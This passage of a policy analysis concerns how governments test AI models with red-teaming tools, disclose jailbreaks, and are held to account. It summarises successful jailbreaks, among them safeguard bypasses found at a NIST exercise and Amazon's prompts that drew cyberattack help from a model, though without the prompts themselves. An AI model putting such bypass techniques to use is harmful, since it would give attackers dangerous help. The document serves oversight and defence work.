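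An AI weakness may also affect many companies. In the Gray Swan contest, attacks that beat the most resistant model often worked on its competitors, so telling only one developer would leave the others exposed. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, argues that existing intake forms, severity scores and timetables were not designed for a flaw that could affect hundreds of millions of users at once. Reaching even one developer can be difficult. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that getting attention for its findings required personal contacts. A government institute has better contacts than most researchers, but may not have them at every company.

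No government seems to have published a position on whether the VEP covers weaknesses in AI models. The security company Rapid7 has called for updates to the process, but its proposals seem mainly to concern software flaws that AI helps to find. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that flaws in AI models pose different problems from software vulnerabilities, and that there was no structured process for reporting them. GCHQ publicly described Britain's similar process in 2018, but it is unclear whether UK AISI's findings would go through it.

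CNAS's proposal is the most useful starting point. Its criteria for assessing a jailbreak are how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working through long conversations and agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could reproduce it. These criteria suit AI models better than the VEP's. But the proposal lacks the VEP's presumption in favour of disclosure and its annual review of secrets, both of which a process for AI should have.

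It should also require the government to show the developer its evidence. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June followed reports that researchers at Amazon and other companies had jailbroken the model. According to CNAS, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, while officials said the report came from a highly credible partner. If Anthropic's account is right, the government restricted the model without giving the company what it needed to reproduce and fix the flaw.

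Even if the government does not change the VEP, a developer that lends a tool could require the authority by contract to report every successful type of attack directly to the affected companies within, say, 30 days, with a short extension for retesting a fix. The contract should also specify what happens if another agency wants to keep a flaw secret. Otherwise, CAISI might promise OpenAI a report that the Equities Review Board later forbids it to send.

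## Who can hold the developer and the authority to account?

Contract terms on leaks and flaws protect the public only if someone outside the arrangement can find out whether both sides followed them. Legislators, auditors, judges and journalists can try to check, as can anyone who reads a published agreement or files a freedom-of-information request. None of them seems to have examined the loan of a red-teaming tool, so the best evidence comes from disputes over model tests.

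### Published agreements

The simplest check is to read the agreement, which is easier in Britain than in the United States because DSIT published its two memoranda in full, while CAISI seems only to have announced its agreements. Republic World's *US Commerce Dept. Quietly Deletes AI Security Testing Deal* carries a Reuters report that the Commerce Department's page announcing the agreements in May 2026 had disappeared and that its address later redirected to CAISI's website. Reuters could not establish why. The public lost little, because NIST's version of the announcement was still available elsewhere.

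Even a published agreement may leave out the important terms, because the rules for an attack model would probably be in a separate, confidential contract.

Publishing a promise does not show whether a company kept it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was 53%. On protecting model weights, the promise that matters most if a government holds a copy of an attack model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores were based only on what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so a company that scored zero may have had good security without disclosing it. Outsiders could not tell whether it did, because the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises.

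### Freedom-of-information requests

Under the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The law does not cover private companies, so a request could cover CAISI's emails about borrowing GPT-Red but not OpenAI's. If CAISI had only hosted access to the tool, it might have no copy to disclose.

Four of the law's exemptions matter most here. Agencies can withhold classified information (Exemption 1), information that another law protects (Exemption 3), companies' trade secrets and confidential business information (Exemption 4), and privileged internal documents such as advice and drafts (Exemption 5). If a developer lent a tool under a cooperative research and development agreement, the law on those agreements would also bar the agency from disclosing the developer's trade secrets and let it withhold some joint research results for up to five years.

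A lawsuit over the White House's framework for reviewing new models shows how broadly agencies can interpret exemptions from disclosure. In August 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only selected companies would see the rules. Three days later, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested them under FOIA, and it then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

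Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for four government bodies, withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. The office cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5 for the framework itself, which is seven pages long.

Some of those pages may deserve secrecy. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the June order lets officials classify the tests that decide which models the framework covers. But withholding every page is hard to defend. Exemption 5 mainly protects advice given before a decision, and companies had already seen the finished framework and agreed to it. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* also implied that parts were unclassified, saying that the government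 still did not have to "broadcast them to everyone". A judge can read the pages in private and order the release of any that the exemptions do not cover.

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers government departments, and therefore UK AISI. The institute can withhold trade secrets and information whose release would harm a company's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs that in disclosure. It can also withhold material that a company gave it in confidence, which would cover a borrowed tool. The terms of the loan should be easier to get, because an agreement the institute negotiated is not normally information it obtained from the company.

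Security is the stronger barrier to disclosure in Britain. GCHQ is outside the Freedom of Information Act, and other public bodies need not disclose information that came from GCHQ or relates to it. Documents about the help that GCHQ's NCSC gave UK AISI after the July accident would therefore probably be exempt. A requester can appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal, but the model may be obsolete by the time they win.

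### Legislatures and the letter from UK AISI

Legislators can ask for information that the public cannot see. In August 2026, five Democratic senators, including the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the administration how it decides that a model is too dangerous to release. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes their complaint. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, which would let officials protect real secrets without withholding everything else. But individual senators cannot issue a subpoena, and their party did not control the committees that can. The administration does not seem to have replied publicly.

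The British government has been inconsistent about disclosing which models UK AISI can access before release. In January 2026, an MP asked which developers had given the institute early access. Narayan declined to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release. If it was safe to name those two models, the sensitivities probably do not apply to every model, and the government may be more willing to discuss access when it has some to report.

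The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet the institute as part of an inquiry into AI and the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained that the institute had left the request unconfirmed for almost two months and then offered a date when MPs were away. In a letter on its access to models, published in September, the institute disclosed that Anthropic had given Mythos 5.1 to nobody outside the United States. The letter gave the public the details the minister had refused to provide in January (the developer, the model and British testers' lack of access), and this does not seem to have harmed anyone's security.

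Some secrecy remained after the letter. The October announcement that testing had resumed did not identify all the models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A Commons committee can call for witnesses and papers, but it has few practical sanctions and cannot compel a company's staff in California to attend. Ministers decide what civil servants may tell it.

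OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta sent representatives to a hearing with MPs, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. Anthropic's witness promised to withdraw a model if UK AISI or the intelligence agencies produced convincing evidence that it was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Anthropic would presumably decide whether the evidence was convincing. OpenAI's witness added that the company does not always control models that others host.

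The committee's eventual report called for a law. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists ten weaknesses the committee identified, including no legal power to access models, no independent checks on developers' claims and poor protection for whistleblowers. None mentions testing tools, so even this law might let a developer withhold an attack model.

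### Auditors, inspectors general and courts

Auditors can go further than MPs because they have a right to read an agency's files. The GAO could check whether CAISI kept proper logs of a borrowed tool and report sensitive findings to Congress in a restricted version. The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could do the same and also subpoena documents from a developer. Auditors face tighter limits on intelligence work. The Defense Secretary, whose department includes the NSA, can stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds but has to tell Congress.

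Britain's National Audit Office also has a right to see departments' documents, but it mainly examines how they spend money, and it has no general right to search a developer's files. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees GCHQ, so it would be better placed than the Business and Trade Committee to investigate if GCHQ borrowed UK AISI's copy of an attack model. No auditor on either side of the Atlantic seems to have published a review of a tool loan.

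Courts can force a government to produce evidence, but only if somebody with a legal grievance brings a case. A company that loses the right to sell a model has such a grievance, but a member of the public who suspects that CAISI misused GPT-Red probably does not, unless CAISI has also refused them a document. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a developer challenging one would mostly have to rely on constitutional arguments. In Britain, a court can review a minister's decision, but UK AISI could not sue OpenAI for declining to lend a tool it never promised. British judges can also hear secret evidence in closed sessions, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the excluded party but cannot freely discuss the evidence with them.

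### The press and the unpublished American report

The press uncovered the clearest case of a government withholding red-teaming results. In October 2024, testers spent two days attacking AI products at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, as part of a NIST programme. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) explains that four companies volunteered products and that the testers came from the best performers in an earlier online contest with 457 participants. The testers also had to judge whether NIST's list of AI risks worked as a guide for red-teaming.

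Testers found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an investigation by WIRED. Meta's Llama model, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in certain languages. Some categories on NIST's list were reportedly too vague to use. Without the number of attempts, the count of 139 is little help in judging how unsafe the products were.

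NIST never published the report. A participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), adding that it was January 2025 and readers could draw their own conclusions. Kennedy et al. refer only to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner" but thank their colleagues at NIST.

The reasons NIST did not publish the study are uncertain. Several people told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden as well. One anonymous participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had turned its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Political caution seems the most likely explanation, but all the evidence for it comes from unnamed people.

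Security would have been a weak reason for withholding the whole report. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the companies could start fixing the flaws immediately, and NIST could have removed the working prompts. CAISI later did something similar when it published general lessons from the Gray Swan contest in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. A FOIA request for the Arlington report might still fail, since officials could call it an unfinished draft or argue that the companies had supplied information in confidence.

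The story took ten months to reach the public, and it did so only because participants talked. A tool loan would involve fewer people, and they would risk more by talking. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that strict non-disclosure agreements cover UK AISI's staff, and some British officials could also face prosecution under the Official Secrets Act for a damaging leak.

### The action against Claude Fable 5

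In June 2026, the US government restricted a model because of a red-teaming result that it did not publish. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone, as IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports.

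The main evidence reportedly came from Amazon, whose researchers had used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide information useful in cyberattacks. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5 e Fable 5* reports that the researchers used the model to find vulnerabilities in at least four pieces of software. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. A source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests for that reason. The newsletter aicentral, in *Investor and Informant*, claims that at least five other companies also contacted officials, but does not establish what they had found.

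Officials may have had a second reason. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of already using the same method. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised it and that the company blocks access from China.

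Each side blames the other for the shutdown. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, but he refused. Amodei argued that Amazon had found only a narrow way around the safeguards. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said the company got 90 minutes' notice. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company. Both accounts could be true if the 90 minutes ran from the final demand.

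The public got statements from Anthropic and Sacks, and much reporting based on unnamed sources. Amazon said it does not share the details of its discussions with governments. Officials do not seem to have published Amazon's tests, a success rate or a comparison with other models.

Outside experts disputed different parts of the case. Stamos, the former Facebook security chief, saw no risk beyond that of other public models, and Anthropic made a similar point about OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Luta Security's chief executive denied that Amazon had found a jailbreak, calling the prompts a way of testing defences. Stamos also told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order, according to the Los Angeles Times. That is an exaggeration, since Amazon's researchers were worried enough to report the result. Stamos works for an AI security company, and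 he may not have seen whatever information officials had about China.

The public evidence supports the claim that Fable's safeguards failed on some requests, but not the stronger claim that Fable gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. To test the second claim, officials could have sent the same requests to GPT-5.5 and a leading Chinese model, then published how often each model helped, without revealing the prompts. They could also have asked UK AISI, which had already tested Fable. There seems to be no public record that they did either.

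The order's timing was also odd, because Anthropic had worked with the government to look for flaws before the launch and officials reportedly raised no objection to the release, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A serious flaw can still turn up after a launch, so this does not prove the order was unjustified. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* notes that the government later partly lifted the restrictions.

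### Tester, customer and gatekeeper

Amazon had an obvious conflict of interest in the Fable case, although it is hard to say whether it favored Anthropic or worked against it. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed according to IBTimes UK, and also its main cloud provider, so it lost money every day that Fable was offline. But it also competes with Anthropic, and the order did not affect Amazon's own models.

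The government also has several roles. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, issued the Fable order. Later in June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office pressed OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would at first approve access "on a customer by customer basis". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then warned him not to go ahead without approval from more agencies.

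OpenAI objected to making such approval permanent, but defended the staged release as a sensible response to uncertainty about a more capable model. The White House described its role as working with AI companies on shared approaches to the technology's challenges. Neither seems to have published the criteria for approving a customer, and OpenAI did not name the customers that were approved.

OpenAI's September discount for the same government also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month. OpenAI says more than one million government employees already have access to ChatGPT, and at full price, licences for one million people would cost $180 million a year. OpenAI says it offered the discount because public servants, especially those defending networks, should have the best tools. The government's purchasing agency, GSA, says the deal saves taxpayers money and lets agencies pay only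 for what they use. GSA also invites other AI companies to make offers.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI gave the discount in return for approval of GPT-5.6. The deal extends an offer from the year before, so it has an ordinary commercial explanation. But a company that needs the government's approval has a reason to be generous, and agencies that depend on a cheap product have a reason to be lenient with its maker. If CAISI found a serious flaw in ChatGPT, publishing it would embarrass the departments that had just signed up.

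Anthropic's experience shows how a company's dispute with a government customer can raise doubts about the government's motives for regulating it. The Fable order came three months after the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk for refusing to loosen its limits on military use. Officials gave security as the reason for the order, and no document shows that they were punishing Anthropic, but the earlier dispute made the accusation plausible. Anthropic sued over the label, which a federal judge called "Orwellian", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

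There are reasonable arguments for combining these roles, but they support sharing expertise rather than letting one department test a product, buy it and decide who else may have it. A government learns about a model's faults by using it, and only the government has its spies' knowledge of foreign hackers. Hiring three separate teams with the same rare skills would also be wasteful. The Commons committee wants a regulator separate from UK AISI, which would at least divide testing from enforcement.

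Individuals can have conflicts of interest too, and the two countries have treated them very differently. Collin Burns lost his job as head of CAISI after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the post. In Britain, Matt Clifford planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) called this a clear conflict and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. An authority that borrowed a developer's tool would need to answer the same question about anyone with access to the tool.

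### Six remedies

None of the three cases involved lending a tool, so the table treats each remedy as if it also covered model tests and orders based on those tests. Its judgements are inferences.

| Remedy | Unpublished NIST report | UK AISI's access | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Would have shown that a report was due | Would have shown which models the institute lacked | Little help, unless it listed tests by other companies |
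| Published terms | Could have committed NIST to publish | Would have shown whether Anthropic broke a promise or simply declined | Could have entitled Anthropic to see the evidence |
| Use logs for an auditor | Little help, since nobody disputes that the tests took place | Little help, since there was no test to log | Could have confirmed what Amazon ran, if the rule covered Amazon |
| Notice of redactions | Would have revealed the missing report | Would have replaced silence with a count of unnamed models | Would have shown whether officials relied on secret evidence |
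| Time limits | Would have forced NIST to publish or explain | Would have set an end date for the American review | Would have made the order lapse unless officials renewed it |
| Equal access for evaluators | Others could have repeated the attacks | Britain could have applied on the same terms as anyone else | A second team could have checked Amazon's result |

Time limits would probably have made the biggest difference, because in each case officials could delay indefinitely without consequence. A deadline might make a working attack public before the developer has fixed the flaw, but extensions would solve this, provided that somebody outside the testing office has to approve them in writing. Security also becomes a weaker excuse for delay over time. By late 2026, the Llama model from the Arlington exercise was two years old, and a summary of its failures would have helped hardly any criminals.

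A *public register of hand-overs* could list the developer, the recipient, the kind of tool, the dates and whether the recipient got a copy. The objection is that it would tell thieves where to look. That is a serious worry if a small office holds the weights of an attack model, but with hosted access the recipient has no weights to steal. Entries could appear six months late and leave out locations, and any loan to an intelligence agency could go on a private list for the legislators who oversee it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election?* describes a similar request from MPs in 2024, that the institute disclose which models it had tested before release, summarise the results and say whether it had asked for changes. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also wanted the government to name any developer that refused access.

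Officials could publish rules about who may use a tool, for how long and who sees the results, and keep a test's pass mark in a classified annex. Publishing the pass mark might help companies or criminals to get around the test, but the other rules would not reveal it. The technology site TNW argues that secret rules also favour large companies, which know the rules, over smaller rivals, which do not. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the review framework. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* reported that ARI's president, Brad Carson, had earlier argued that rules can restrain AI companies only if outsiders know what they are. A developer might refuse to sign a public agreement, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI both signed such agreements in Britain.

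*Opening use logs to an independent auditor* is the only one of the six options that could catch an authority using a tool for something it had not admitted to. The logs would contain working attacks on named products, so the auditor should read them on the authority's premises and take away only notes. With hosted access, the auditor could also compare the developer's count of sessions with the authority's, and a large difference would suggest that one of them had deleted records. An intelligence agency with its own copy could still run the tool on a machine that keeps no log, and an auditor would probably never know.

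A *notice of redactions* is the least burdensome measure. Stating that the authority removed something from a report on a chatbot's safeguards reveals little. Officials sometimes object that even admitting a secret exists can give it away, which can be true of a spying operation. But British law already requires such a notice in a more sensitive area. When the prime minister has material cut from a report by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the report must say so. Anthropic has accepted the same principle in its contract with METR.

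*Equal access for qualified outside evaluators* is the hardest remedy to get right. Each additional user might leak the tool or lose a password, and some will not have security clearance. The best way to reduce these risks is to let evaluators submit a model and receive its scores, as already happens with the Gray Swan attacks, instead of giving them a copy of the tool. "Equal" should mean that anyone who meets published standards on skill, security and conflicts of interest can apply, and that the developer cannot reject applicants merely for being critical. Outsiders could not judge the quality of the tool's attacks from scores alone, so at least one of them would need deeper access under supervision.
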